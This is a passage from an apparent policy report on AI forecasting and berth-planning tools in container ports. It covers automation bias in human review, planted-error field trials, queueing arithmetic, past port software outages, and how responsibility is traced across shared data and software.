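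Port planners could easily develop similar habits, because captains tend to thank them for finding an earlier berth and argue when told to wait. A planner with no instructions about what to check may look mainly for errors that keep a ship waiting unnecessarily, and miss those that would require her to delay one.

The participants then designed better screens. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers so that they could concentrate on the important ones. Two groups left out a button to accept or reject each answer, because with one they felt tempted to grade everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange student answers with colleagues. A similar board could help a control room where each shift otherwise discovers the same oddities alone.

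This is a problem for the named-person view. Someone who must approve every plan needs an approval button, and the workshops suggest the button can lead conscientious people to redo the AI's work until they run out of time. But Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors participants caught with the old screen or the new designs. The participants were also new to the job and had no ships waiting.

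### Aids to review

Engineers often propose showing how confident the AI is in its answers. The workshop participants also asked for this, and one wanted to start with the answers that had the lowest confidence. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Showing a confidence level beside every plan may just give reviewers more to read. Using it to decide which plans they see first may work better, but this depends on the program reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in its worst plans, reviewers would see those plans last.

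In a stricter version, called selective prediction, the AI gives no advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians in which this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a problem that was there. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of advice as reassurance, much as Skitka's students did. A berth program that withholds advice should therefore show clearly that it has not checked the plan.

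Another approach makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes such "cognitive forcing" designs as an attempt to reduce over-reliance. A possible drawback, as with the pathologists, is that people who have formed an opinion may defend it against good advice. At Harnmouth, a planner could mark where she would put the two or three most difficult ships before seeing the program's plan. Doing this for every ship would take almost as long as planning by hand.

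Explanations may be more useful outside the shift. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay that shows controllers which strategy the agent chose in each conflict. The developers think this detail is essential for testing the agent and building trust, but that it would burden controllers during routine work. This is their judgement, and they had not compared the two settings. A terminal could likewise replay last week's worst plans in a training session and keep the live screen simple.

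Planted errors test whether anybody is checking, and researchers often use them in experiments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decisions in medical emergencies, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that people stopped trusting the system. They also placed the errors in borderline cases to make them believable.

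One wrong recommendation in four is far more than a port would tolerate from its software. People probably watch more closely when errors are common, so a terminal that tested its planners at that rate would overestimate how well they catch mistakes in ordinary work. Planting a few errors a month among thousands of ordinary plans would be a more realistic test. It might also keep planners alert, though planners who expect planted errors may reject more good plans.

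Regular manual practice is the least tested of these measures. Gaube and colleagues recommend investing deliberately in training to prevent skill loss, citing, among other evidence, a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. According to Aviation Today, it stands to reason that pilots who switch off the computer to practise would also monitor it better. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown how many manual shifts a planner needs or how much they improve her ability to catch errors.

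Whichever measures a port chooses, it should probably start them on the first day the system is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later. Suppliers like to launch with easy cases, which help sales but lead planners to think that checking is a waste of time.

### Experienced staff and a trial in a real port

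Port planners differ from students in a simulator in ways that could make them better or worse at catching errors. The students had known their task for less than an hour, nothing depended on the result, and they could not phone anyone. A planner knows the ships, can call the captain and has to face the crane supervisor the next morning, all of which should help her catch more errors.

On the other hand, the students' sessions took little more than an hour, and their aid was wrong for 12% of events. A planner may work nights, use a program for years and see a serious error once a month. Her employer also wants to keep the ships moving. A short experiment cannot show how years of mostly correct plans affect her attention. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends how to study people who use an algorithm repeatedly, which suggests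 that researchers recognise the gap.

A field trial could fill much of the gap in evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes. Six container terminals that already use a berth-planning program could take part for at least a year. Each week, the researchers would insert two errors into each terminal's plans, such as assigning a ship to a closed berth, leaving out a ship, or placing together two cargoes that must stay apart. A supervisor who knew about the errors would cancel any that a planner approved, so that no ship or crane moved because of the test. Planners would know that tests were taking place but not when.

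In randomly chosen weeks, planners' screens would show the program's plan at once. In the other weeks, planners would first mark their own choice for the hardest ships. The researchers would count both the errors that planners caught and the good plans that they rejected, because either figure alone is misleading. For a sample of days, off-duty planners would also plan the same ships by hand. The study would then have results for the person alone, the program alone and both together, which Vaccaro and colleagues required of every experiment they included.

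By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 42 planted errors per screen to distinguish a detection rate of 60 percent from one of 30 percent. Six terminals would produce the 84 needed for both screens in seven weeks. The trial would need nearly 400 per screen to distinguish 60 percent from 50 percent, and more in practice, because one planner's answers tend to resemble each other. Results from the rest of the year would show whether detection falls as planners get used to the program.

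The terminals would have to promise not to use the test results against individual planners. If planners' pay depended on their scores, they would look for planted errors and neglect the ships. The terminals would also have to promise to publish bad results, which is harder.

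## Whether a wrong forecast or berth plan can cause serious harm

A planner who catches most bad plans will still miss a few, and the case for strict rules depends partly on how much harm those few can do. People who want light rules for planning tools think that a wrong arrival forecast or berth plan wastes time and money but does little other harm. The EU's AI Act is broadly consistent with this view, since it leaves tools that only optimise outside its high-risk class. People who want stricter rules reply that delay alone can harm a country. If its main port handles few containers for several weeks, factories may run out of parts and hospitals may run out of supplies.

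Which side is right about a given port depends largely on how full the port is and whether its cargo can go somewhere else.

### Why delay grows quickly in a busy port

The simplest model of a queue has one berth, and its formula is

average wait = service time × u/(1 − u)

where the service time is how long a ship occupies the berth on average, and u is the share of the berth's capacity in use. The model assumes that ships arrive at random and that the time each one needs at the berth also varies randomly.

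The fraction u/(1 − u) is the average number of ships that a new arrival finds ahead of it, including the one at the berth. In the long run, the number of ships rises from two to three as often as it falls from three to two, so three ships are u times as likely as two, four are u times as likely as three, and so on. Averaging over these possibilities gives u/(1 − u). The new arrival waits, on average, one service time for each ship ahead.

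Having several berths reduces the wait, because a ship can take whichever becomes free first. The figures below for two and four berths come from the Erlang C formula, the standard extension of the model to more than one berth.

| Capacity used | Wait with one berth | Two berths | Four berths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 service times | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

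If ships need 20 hours each, the wait for a single berth is about two days when the berth is occupied 70 percent of the time and seven and a half days when it is occupied 90 percent of the time.

Container ships follow timetables, so these figures will often be too high. If every ship needed the same time at a single berth, the wait would halve, and if the ships also arrived evenly spaced, no ship would wait. The formula is more useful for showing how the wait changes as a port fills up than for predicting its length.

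Suppose a terminal has four berths, and its planning program adds two hours to each ship's 20-hour stay through small mistakes, such as sending cranes to the wrong place.

| Capacity used before the mistakes | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 hours | 13 hours |
| 80% | 15 hours | 34 hours |
| 90% | 39 hours | 538 hours |

In the last row, the terminal uses 99 percent of its capacity, and the wait is more than three weeks. The queue would take months to grow that long, and shipping lines would go elsewhere first. Still, a two-hour mistake that is a nuisance at one terminal can be a crisis at another. A law that classifies software only by its function would put the software at both terminals in the same class.

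### How full ports are

The World Bank published a guide to container terminals on 30 October 2026. According to PortNews' *World Bank says ports can boost capacity by cutting non-cargo ship time*, container ships waited an average of 12.3 hours for a berth in 2025 and spent 46.5 percent of their time in port not loading or unloading. Terminals worldwide used an average of 72.2 percent of their capacity, and the guide's forecast for 2030 is 73.1 percent. Congestion becomes more likely when a terminal uses more than 70 percent of its capacity, and the risk rises sharply above 80 percent, though the workable level varies between terminals.

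The average terminal is therefore already slightly above the first threshold. The thresholds seem closer to a rule of thumb than to a measurement like the waiting time, but they fit the shape of the formula.

Measured waiting times can also understate a queue. The World Bank's earlier report, *The Container Port Performance Index 2020 to 2024* (2025), measures time in port from when a ship reaches the anchorage or the pilot station. This excludes any time a ship loses by slowing down in the open ocean because its berth is full.

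The consultancy Drewry, cited by India Seatrade News (2026), found that ships worldwide waited nearly twice as long in the first seven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2019. At nine major ports it studied, container volumes rose 28 percent between 2019 and 2026, while capacity rose only 21 percent.

If those nine ports had been using 70 percent of their capacity in 2019, they would now be using about 74 percent. At a terminal with four berths, the wait predicted by the formula would rise by about a third, well short of double. Fuller terminals probably explain only part of the change, and Drewry doesn't attribute all of it to capacity either. Weather has also contributed, with typhoons in China pushing the average wait for a berth to 3.6 days in early August.

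Averaged over seven years, the nine ports' volumes grew by about 3.6 percent a year and their capacity by 2.8 percent. That gap is smaller than the one between the 3 and 5 percent growth forecasts for Harnmouth's new berth (decision C). A capacity forecast that is slightly too low may do no visible harm for years, but it leaves the port fuller than planned, so each later mistake in an arrival forecast or a berth plan causes more delay. The capacity forecast may therefore do the most to make the other two tools dangerous, even though it seems the least likely to contribute to an accident.

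### When port software stopped working

Several ports have lost software they depend on. Most of these cases involved the terminal operating system, which records where each container is and directs its movement.

Felixstowe, Britain's busiest container port, switched to a new terminal operating system called nGen on 10 June 2018. Lorry drivers queued for up to 16 hours. The port's owner, Hutchison Ports, expected normal service within 24 to 36 hours, according to Port Technology's *New Port of Felixstowe System Causes Delays* (2018).

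Two months later, some lines were still cancelling calls. Others left before the port had finished loading or unloading their containers, freight forwarders complained in The Maritime Executive's *UK Forwarders Report Continued Disruption at Felixstowe* (2018). The volume of cargo leaving by rail fell 23 percent, as Port Technology's *Felixstowe Rail Volumes Down 23% After Port IT Issues* reports. An unnamed source quoted in the East Anglian Daily Times said that staff were entering data by hand and productivity had dropped to around 50 percent. The port's own figure, for a later week, was 80 percent of the earlier level, with 66,000 TEU crossing the quay, according to FreightWaves' *Port of Felixstowe still not up to speed*. (A TEU is the volume of a standard 20-foot container.)

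After five months, some diverted services had not returned, according to Lloyd's List's *Felixstowe's 'minor teething issues' continue to bite*, though a shortage of hauliers was adding to the delays. In November 2020 the hauliers' association still blamed the switch for lower productivity (RHA, *Container Tetris set to cause Christmas misery*, 2020). It thought the system was sound but had been rushed into use. By then the pandemic and the end of the Brexit transition period were also straining the port, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble still came from the software.

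On 4 July 2023, a ransomware attack disabled the central system that controls all the container terminals at Nagoya, Japan's busiest port (Industrial Cyber, *Operations at Japan's Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack*, 2023). Ransomware is malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays. The port could not receive containers for two days and then announced that it would restart, according to MCAC's *Japan's largest port hit with ransomware attack*.

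Nagoya handles about a tenth of Japan's trade and more than two million containers a year. At that average rate, a two-day closure would have held up about 11,000 containers. BeyondMachines (2023) reported that Toyota planned to suspend a line that packs parts for export, so the closure had affected a factory within the week.

DP World Australia also lost about three days to a cyber incident in November 2023. It disconnected its systems from the internet after detecting an intruder, so lorries could not collect or deliver containers at its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle. About 30,000 containers piled up. Auckland's port spent years trying to automate its container terminal, then abandoned the project in 2022 and wrote off about NZ$65 million.

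The most serious recent case is in Durban, South Africa. Durban Gateway Terminal, which handles nearly half the country's container cargo, switched to a new terminal operating system in August 2026. UA.News' *Durban port vessels wait 12 days on average*, which relays reporting by the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, gives these figures:

- Between 14 August and 10 September, the terminal handled about 30 percent less cargo than its average for the previous four months.
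- Ships were waiting about 12 days at anchor in late October.
- A freight forwarders' association estimated that the terminal needed to move 5,000 containers a day to clear the backlog within 30 days, but its target was 3,400.

The delays had begun before the switch, so the new software made an existing queue worse.

### Why recovery takes longer than the fault

A terminal can take weeks to clear its backlog of ships after its software is repaired. Suppose a terminal normally uses 80 percent of its capacity, and a fault cuts the cargo it handles by 30 percent for 28 days, as in Durban. The terminal then runs at 56 percent of capacity instead of 80, and after four weeks the backlog equals 6.7 days of work at full capacity. Once the fault is fixed, the terminal has only its spare 20 percent of capacity to clear the backlog, which takes another 34 days.

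The general rule is

recovery time = length of fault × share of work lost × u/(1 − u)

The last term is the same fraction as in the queue formula. At 70 percent of capacity, the terminal would recover from the same fault in about 20 days, but at 90 percent it would need 76. These are calculations, not records from any port, and they assume that no ships go elsewhere.

In Britain, ships could use other ports. When a member of the House of Lords asked about Felixstowe, the government replied that the port's operations were a matter for the operator and that the country's container ports together had easily enough capacity before Christmas, according to Parallel Parliament. In South Africa, where one terminal handles nearly half the cargo, President Ramaphosa promised to monitor the situation until normal operations resumed. The effect of a disruption at Harnmouth would depend on how far away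 the next container port was and whether it had room.

### How much these cases prove about AI

The ports in these cases had lost the use of ordinary software or had struggled to introduce it. Nobody had followed a bad recommendation from an AI system. The cases show how much a port depends on its software and how long the effects of losing it can last.

A wrong berth plan would rarely do as much damage as the disruption at Durban. A failed terminal operating system can stop every crane at once, whereas a bad plan usually affects a few ships for a day or two, and planners revise it several times in that period. Arrival forecasts become more accurate as the ship approaches. The program's advice would have to cut the terminal's output by nearly a third for a month, without anybody overruling it, to match the damage at Durban. That is hard to imagine if the staff can still plan by hand.

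Serious harm is easier to imagine if planners can't work without the program. A terminal that has cut its planning team to one person per shift might have no workable substitute when the program breaks down or produces nonsense. In that case the danger comes from losing the tool, and a tested fallback would probably protect the port better than a more accurate program. Installation could also cause problems, because an AI planning tool has to exchange data with the terminal operating system. Connecting the two could cause the kind of "communication inconsistencies" that Felixstowe reported in its container yard.

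There appears to be no documented case in which an AI forecast or berth plan caused a serious accident or a prolonged shutdown at a port. The closest example is the poorly calibrated congestion tool at Mombasa, but the account of it mentions no injury or closure.

This is weak evidence of safety. The tools are new, and even Qingdao's has been in operation for only about a year. If 20 ports had each used such a tool for a year without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one incident in every seven years of use at a port, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Incidents may also go unrecorded. Accident investigators look into collisions and deaths, not queues, and a port that finds a ship waiting two days too long has little reason to investigate whether a forecast was to blame.

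### Shocks that are missing from the data

An average error measured in ordinary months, such as Incheon's 4.5 minutes, is a poor guide to how well a forecast will perform when trade changes suddenly. In early 2022 more than 100 container ships were waiting for Los Angeles and Long Beach, where ships had normally gone almost straight to a berth before the pandemic. A model trained on voyages up to 2019 would have had no examples of such a queue. From late 2023, attacks on shipping in the Red Sea led many lines to sail around Africa, so ships reached European ports later and from a different direction.

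These diversions contributed to renewed congestion, according to the World Bank's *The Container Port Performance Index 2025*. One reason is that delayed ships tend to arrive together. The index report calls this "burst congestion", as gCaptain's *Container Contagion* explains. Breakbulk News' *Ports Are Becoming Shock Amplifiers* notes that it strains berths, labour and yards even at well-equipped ports.

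Ships that arrive close together can face long waits even without any extra cargo. If seven ships arrive at one berth a day apart and each needs 20 hours, none of them waits. If all seven arrive together at the start of the week, the last waits 120 hours and the average wait is 60 hours, although the berth does the same work. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of weekly traffic could therefore fail to predict these delays.

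Timetables are not much help in such conditions. In July 2026, late ships arrived an average of six days behind schedule, and reliability had fallen at all 14 of Asia's busiest ports, according to Indian Transport & Logistics' *Asian port congestion drives sharp fall in vessel reliability* (2026).

After a shock, a machine-learning model may have to forecast waits far longer than any in its training data, which many models do badly. Its inputs can also stop indicating what they used to. For example, a model that estimates the queue by counting ships at anchor might predict a short wait when few ships are anchored only because shipping lines have told them to slow down hundreds of kilometres away. Retraining helps only gradually. If the supplier retrains the model every month on the last 12 months of voyages, only about a twelfth of those voyages will reflect the new conditions after the first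 month.

An optimiser that doesn't learn from old voyages avoids these problems, but its plans still depend on the arrival times it receives. Its penalties may also suit only quiet weeks, and without a cap on waiting time, it could postpone the same small ship for days.

How much harm this adds is uncertain. The queue off California formed because more cargo arrived than the ports and inland warehouses could handle, not because of a bad forecast, and once it had formed, everybody could see it. A wrong forecast probably matters more at the beginning of a shock, when the port still has time to hire extra crews or ask lines to hold ships back, and again near the end, when it has to decide whether to keep those crews. This is an inference, since no port seems to have published how an AI forecast performed through either disruption.

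Average delays have swung sharply in recent years, but the World Bank's index scores have varied only modestly, which the Bank takes as a sign of resilience. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scores are worldwide averages and don't show whether a country with one large port would be as resilient.

### How similar forecasts could move a queue

Congestion already spreads between ports even without AI. A ship stuck in one port is unavailable elsewhere, as gCaptain points out, so a delay in Asia can leave a European exporter without a ship. Ships diverted from Felixstowe caused delays at other British ports in 2018. A trade source quoted by S&P Global later said that many more ships called at Liverpool after Felixstowe became congested in 2020. Liverpool then had delays too, which its operator blamed on an IT outage, a crowded yard and other causes.

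Shared forecasts could make such diversions larger. Suppose two neighbouring ports can each handle 20 ships a week, and 22 are due at the first and 14 at the second. If one line moves four ships, each port gets 18, which both can handle. But if four lines buy the same forecast, each may move four ships, leaving the first port with 6 and the second with 30. Ten ships then wait at the second port while the first has room for 14 more, even though the forecast was accurate and each line acted sensibly on it.

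Nobody appears to have measured this effect in ports, and several things would limit it. A line can't easily move a ship whose containers have customers near the original port, and the second port may refuse more calls once it is full. The forecast would also change as soon as the lines announced their new plans. The danger is greatest when the lines use the same supplier, are slow to announce their plans and have only two or three ports to choose from.

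Forecasts can also prevent queues. If the same supplier told each line how many ships had already moved, the second, third and fourth lines would probably stay where they were. The World Bank's guide recommends more dynamic berth planning and closer coordination with shipping lines, according to PortNews, and both need shared forecasts. A rule that made ports slow to adopt such tools would also cause delays, although nobody would record them as incidents.

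### Records and tests that could settle the matter

Measuring the risk by waiting for serious incidents would take too long. A regulator that wanted to be 95 percent sure that they occur less than once per 100 years of use at a port would need about 300 years of use without one. In the meantime, ports could keep better records of smaller failures. Whenever a ship waited more than 12 hours longer than expected, the port would record the forecast, the recommended plan, the plan staff used and how full the terminal was. Analysts could then rerun the day with the correct arrival time and estimate how much of the delay came from the forecast and how much from the weather, a strike or a shortage of berths.

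A stress test would give an answer sooner. The supplier would train its forecast only on voyages before 2020, then run it week by week through the pandemic years, using only the data available at each point. It would do the same for the Red Sea diversions, training the forecast only on earlier voyages. A simulated terminal would follow the program's berth plans, and the researchers would compare the results with those from a simple forecast (distance divided by speed) and from experienced planners working by hand. They would run each case at 70, 80 and 90 percent of capacity, because a tool may work well at 70 percent but not at 90.

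The researchers should report the longest wait for any ship, how long the port took to clear the backlog, and whether ships with urgent cargo got through, all of which would matter more than the average error. They should also switch the program off halfway through a busy week to see whether the staff can carry on without it.

A test for knock-on congestion has to include several ports. Three or four neighbouring ports and the shipping lines that use them could take part in a simulated closure, first all using the same forecast and then using different ones. If the shared forecast produced longer queues overall, regulators would have a reason to supervise a supplier that serves all the ports, even if each port's own tests showed no problem.

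Light rules would be easier to defend if the program's errors added only a few hours of waiting at 90 percent of capacity and staff could work without the program, and much harder to defend if a plausible error closed a port for days, particularly a port the country could not replace.

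## Whether responsibility can be traced through shared data and software

When a bad berth plan keeps a ship waiting for a day, the ship's owner will want to know whose mistake it was. The plan may have used a wrong arrival time that came from another shipping line, passed through the port authority's data system and entered a software company's program before a planner at the terminal approved the plan. People who would rely on existing infrastructure law expect the terminal's board to answer for the result. This works only if the board controls the decision and investigators can reconstruct it afterwards. If they can't, the case for putting legal duties on suppliers is stronger. Requiring a named person to approve every plan would still give the owner someone to blame, but that person might not have been able to prevent the error.

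### How responsibility gets lost

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had little control over what happened. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that makes it hard to hold any one person to account. He would instead judge each official separately, by asking whether she contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses her.

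The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold the maker or the user of a machine responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, it may do things that neither could have foreseen, and Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair.

This applies to less port software than one might expect. An ordinary optimiser doesn't learn, and a supplier can leave a trained forecasting model unchanged until the next update. The supplier may be unable to explain why the model predicted 8:00 for a particular ship, but it can measure how often the model is wrong and decide whether to sell it.

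The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that people often hold the wrong person responsible. Her term, the "moral crumple zone", comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident with an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

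Elish studied a small number of accidents in depth, so her work explains how this happens but not how often.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

The usual reply is that people create gaps in responsibility and can close them. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a machine's behaviour depends on the arrangements people make when they design and adopt it. A port can decide who will be responsible for a berth plan before the program produces it, just as a company decides who will sign its accounts.

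Bovens describes four ways to deal with the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its head on everyone's behalf, every member equally, or each person for what she did. A shipping line with a complaint about Harnmouth's terminal would probably choose the organisation, because it can pay and the line wouldn't have to find out what happened inside it. But choosing the organisation is harder when the error passed through four of them.

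The law can also require organisations to settle who does what. Greg Stevens died on a private forestry road in New Zealand in May 2023 when the loaded logging truck he was driving rolled on a bend that was too tight for it. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Widow’s plea* (2026), the judge found that each company had assumed another was making sure the road was safe. The court convicted the forest's owner and the transport contractor of failing to consult and coordinate with the company that managed the forest, and did not have to decide which company should have fixed the bend. It ordered the two to pay NZ$171,258 in reparations and a combined fine of NZ$26,250.

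A similar duty would suit port data, because nobody could then use the excuse that somebody else was checking. But deciding in advance who is responsible doesn't show what went wrong, and a board that pays compensation without finding the fault may have to pay again. A strong company can also use its contracts to pass responsibility to a weaker one.

### One bad berth plan

Suppose two ships, the Alder and the Birch, need the same berth at Harnmouth. The Alder is due at 8:00 on Tuesday and needs 12 hours of work. The Birch, which is only loading, can arrive at the same time and needs 8 hours.

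1. On Monday at 13:00, the Alder's captain tells his shipping line that an engine fault will delay him until 18:00 on Tuesday. The line's office doesn't send the new time to the port until 19:00.
2. The message goes to a shared data platform, which the port authority runs so that lines, terminals and hauliers can exchange information. The platform rejects it because a weekend update changed the date format. Nobody reads the list of rejected messages overnight.
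3. At 18:00, the software company's model forecasts that the Alder will arrive at about 8:00. A version installed on Friday relies on the declared time when a ship's last AIS position is old. The previous version would have marked the arrival as uncertain.
4. The program recommends the Alder for 8:00 and the Birch for 20:00. The planner approves the plan after 40 seconds. Her screen shows no alternatives, and nothing on it tells her that the Alder's declared time is two days old.

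The terminal then tells hauliers to bring the Birch's containers on Tuesday afternoon instead of overnight. The berth is empty on Tuesday morning, but the Birch has nothing to load. By the time its containers arrive, less than 8 hours remain before the Alder needs the berth. The Birch berths at 6:00 on Wednesday, 22 hours late. With the right arrival time, the Birch could have loaded and left before the Alder came, and neither ship would have waited.

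An obvious way to find the cause is to correct one mistake at a time and see whether the Birch still waits.

| What changes | The Birch's delay |
|---|---|
| The line sends the new time at 13:00 | 22 hours |
| The platform accepts the message | 22 hours |
| Both of the above | None |
| The previous model version flags the arrival, and the planner checks it | None |
| The planner calls the Alder without a warning | None |

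The test clears the shipping line, because the platform would have rejected its message at 13:00 too. It also clears the port authority, because the message had not been sent when the program made the plan. Only the software company's and the planner's mistakes mattered individually, and the planner is easier to identify. An investigation could therefore create a moral crumple zone without anyone trying to shift the blame.

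Testing combinations of mistakes avoids this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 15 for four mistakes to 1,023 for ten. The test also doesn't determine how much anyone should pay. The software company and the planner could each have prevented all 22 hours of delay, so adding their shares gives 44 hours, twice what the ship lost. A court would also have to consider other questions, such as who could have prevented the delay most easily.

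### The records an investigator would need

| Step | Record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping line's update | Captain's message, and when the office sent the new time | Shipping line |
| Data platform | Every message received, including rejected ones, with the time and reason | Port authority |
| Forecast and plan | Input data as the program read it, model version, penalties, recommended plan | Software company or terminal |
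| Planner's screen | Alternatives, warnings and the age of the data shown | Perhaps nobody |
| Approval | Time, any changes, whom the planner called, and her reason | Terminal |

The record of what the screen displayed matters most to the planner. Without it, the log would show only that she approved a bad plan in 40 seconds, and she would have to prove from memory that nothing on the screen gave her reason to doubt it.

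Investigators can misread even complete records if the systems' clocks are set differently. Suppose the platform records times in UTC, while the terminal uses local summer time, an hour ahead. The platform would log the message sent at 19:00 local time as 18:00. An investigator who missed the difference would think it had arrived just as the program ran, before the planner approved the plan.

Storing the records is unlikely to be an obstacle. If the program makes a plan every ten minutes and each record takes a megabyte, a year's records need about 53 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Rerunning the program to reproduce a plan is harder. The software company has to keep every old version, and some optimisers make random choices or stop after a fixed time, so the same data can produce a different plan. The log would have to include the starting number for the random choices and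 the point at which the search stopped.

If the planner wrote a reason for each of 72 plans in a shift, at 30 seconds each, she would spend 36 minutes writing, and most of the reasons would be useless. The terminal could instead ask for a reason only when she changes a plan or approves a long delay.

Harnmouth's tools are unlikely to be high-risk, so the AI Act's logging duties probably don't apply to them. The port authority would have to require these records through its lease and the data platform's rules.

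### Divided control in Rotterdam

The closest study of how a port shares such duties, *Navigating cyber resilience in seaports* by Punt, Monstadt and colleagues, examined how organisations at the Port of Rotterdam prepared for cyberattacks. The researchers analysed 46 documents, took part in 15 events between June 2020 and April 2022, and interviewed 18 people from bodies such as the port authority, ministries, port companies and consultancies.

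The interviewees felt a shared responsibility, and port organisations held joint crisis exercises. But the arrangements were informal and depended on trust and personal contacts. Many organisations had no incident response plan. Several public bodies had started their own work on cyber resilience without coordinating with each other. A security officer at a logistics company complained that each arrived with a slightly different assessment and considered itself the most important.

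Companies were also reluctant to share information. The same security officer worried that clients would cancel their contracts if he told them about a ransomware attack. Dutch law at the time allowed the national cybersecurity centre to share its information only with public authorities and providers of critical infrastructure. Fewer than 100 organisations counted as critical providers. Their suppliers got no information or support from the centre, even when a provider depended on them.

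If companies hesitate to admit that a criminal attacked them, they will probably be even less willing to admit that their own data or software was wrong. Punt and colleagues did not study forecasting errors, so this is an inference. They studied only one port and found many interviewees through referrals from earlier interviewees, which can leave out people with different views. The interviews took place before NIS2 imposed wider duties on ports, so coordination may have improved since.

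### Shared data and port AI

Research on AI in ports contains little about who is responsible for shared data. Ribeiro, Barata and colleagues (2026) found 210 publications in a large academic database and selected 28 journal articles published since 2024 for *A Recent Review on Artificial Intelligence in Ports*. Most of the tools in those articles relied on near-real-time data from several devices and organisations. Ports do not always have reliable data, and some may have to come from other operators, whose systems are hard to connect.

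Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that ports create governance structures to ensure accountability, and new roles for people who answer for automated decisions, but they do not show that such structures work. Their search terms covered AI and ports but not accountability or liability, so they could easily have missed legal research on the subject.

Their own project, led by the Port of Sines in Portugal, has 35 partners and is developing 28 products, including an open platform for sharing data. If every pair of partners needed its own agreement on who checks the data, there would be 595 agreements. With common rules for a shared platform, each partner would sign only once. A platform therefore makes it much easier to assign responsibility, provided that its rules cover errors as well as access.

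Aalborg University's study of AI adoption in Danish and Dutch ports is due to end in December 2026 and may provide better evidence on how ports organise this work.

The US government has taken a different approach with Freight Logistics Optimization Works (FLOW), a voluntary programme that the Department of Transportation launched in March 2022 after severe port congestion. It began with 18 organisations, including port authorities, shipping lines, terminal operators, retailers and logistics companies. Importers supply data on the goods they have ordered, and logistics companies on their capacity and how much of it is in use. The department's statistics bureau combines the figures and returns totals to the members, so that a port can compare incoming cargo with the available trucks and warehouse space.

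Combining the figures protects trade secrets, which helps persuade competitors to take part, but it also makes errors harder to trace. Suppose a retailer enters 5,000 containers instead of 500, and a terminal brings in extra crews for cargo that never comes. The terminal would see only a total that was 4,500 too high. The bureau could find the mistake if it kept each member's original entry, so an independent steward can keep the data secret and still make errors traceable. No published evaluation appears to have tested whether FLOW's members can trace a bad decision to its source.

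### A chief executive in Auckland

A New Zealand case that did not involve AI shows that courts can trace responsibility through a large port. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a 31-year-old dockworker who was securing cargo on a ship at the Port of Auckland. A foreman had let Kalati and a colleague work beside bays where a crane was unloading containers. The crane operator could not see them, and one lock between the containers was still fastened, so the crane lifted an extra container by one corner until it broke loose.

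The port company had a rule that nobody should be within three container widths (about 7.3 metres) of a working crane. Workers understood the rule differently and often ignored it on the night shift.

The company pleaded guilty to safety offences. The regulator, Maritime New Zealand, also prosecuted the chief executive, Tony Gibson, who was four levels of management removed from the shift managers. A judge convicted him in November 2024 of failing to exercise due diligence, and later fined him NZ$130,000 plus NZ$60,000 in costs. The High Court dismissed his appeal against conviction and sentence on 31 March 2026, according to Courts of New Zealand's *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026). There appears to have been no further appeal.

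The High Court of New Zealand's reasoning in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026) is useful for ports that buy software. The court accepted that directors and other managers also had safety responsibilities, and that a chief executive should not be held responsible for every failure of his company. It asked what a reasonable person in Gibson's position would have done. Gibson knew that suspended loads could kill. Since late 2018 he had also been on notice that the company had trouble monitoring "work as done", meaning what staff actually do rather than what procedures tell them to do. The court agreed with the trial judge that he should have done more to check whether workers followed the rule.

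By analogy, a port executive who knows that planners approve every AI plan within seconds could not rely on a written procedure requiring them to check each one. She would need some measure of what they actually do.

The court also considered the alleged failures separately. The trial judge had acquitted Gibson on the allegation about coordinating dockworkers and crane operators during the pandemic, because he could not be sure that a reasonable chief executive would have done more. Thompson's approach of judging each person's contribution can therefore work in practice.

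But tracing responsibility this way is expensive. The trial lasted seven weeks and produced more than 2,400 pages of testimony and 4,340 pages of exhibits. The prosecution spent about NZ$440,000 on lawyers and NZ$255,000 on expert witnesses, according to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court confirms CEO health and safety duty extends beyond governance*. A regulator may go to this expense after a death but not because a ship waited 22 hours. The rule about cranes was also easy to understand, and no supplier held the records.

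The law behind the conviction will also change on 1 April 2027. Officers' duties will then focus on governance but still include verifying that the business uses its safety resources and processes, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Understanding the changes to health and safety law*. A chief executive could therefore still have to check how work is actually done, though perhaps in less detail. The Labour Party has promised to repeal the change if it wins the November 2026 election, according to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*.

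### Horizon and trust in computer records

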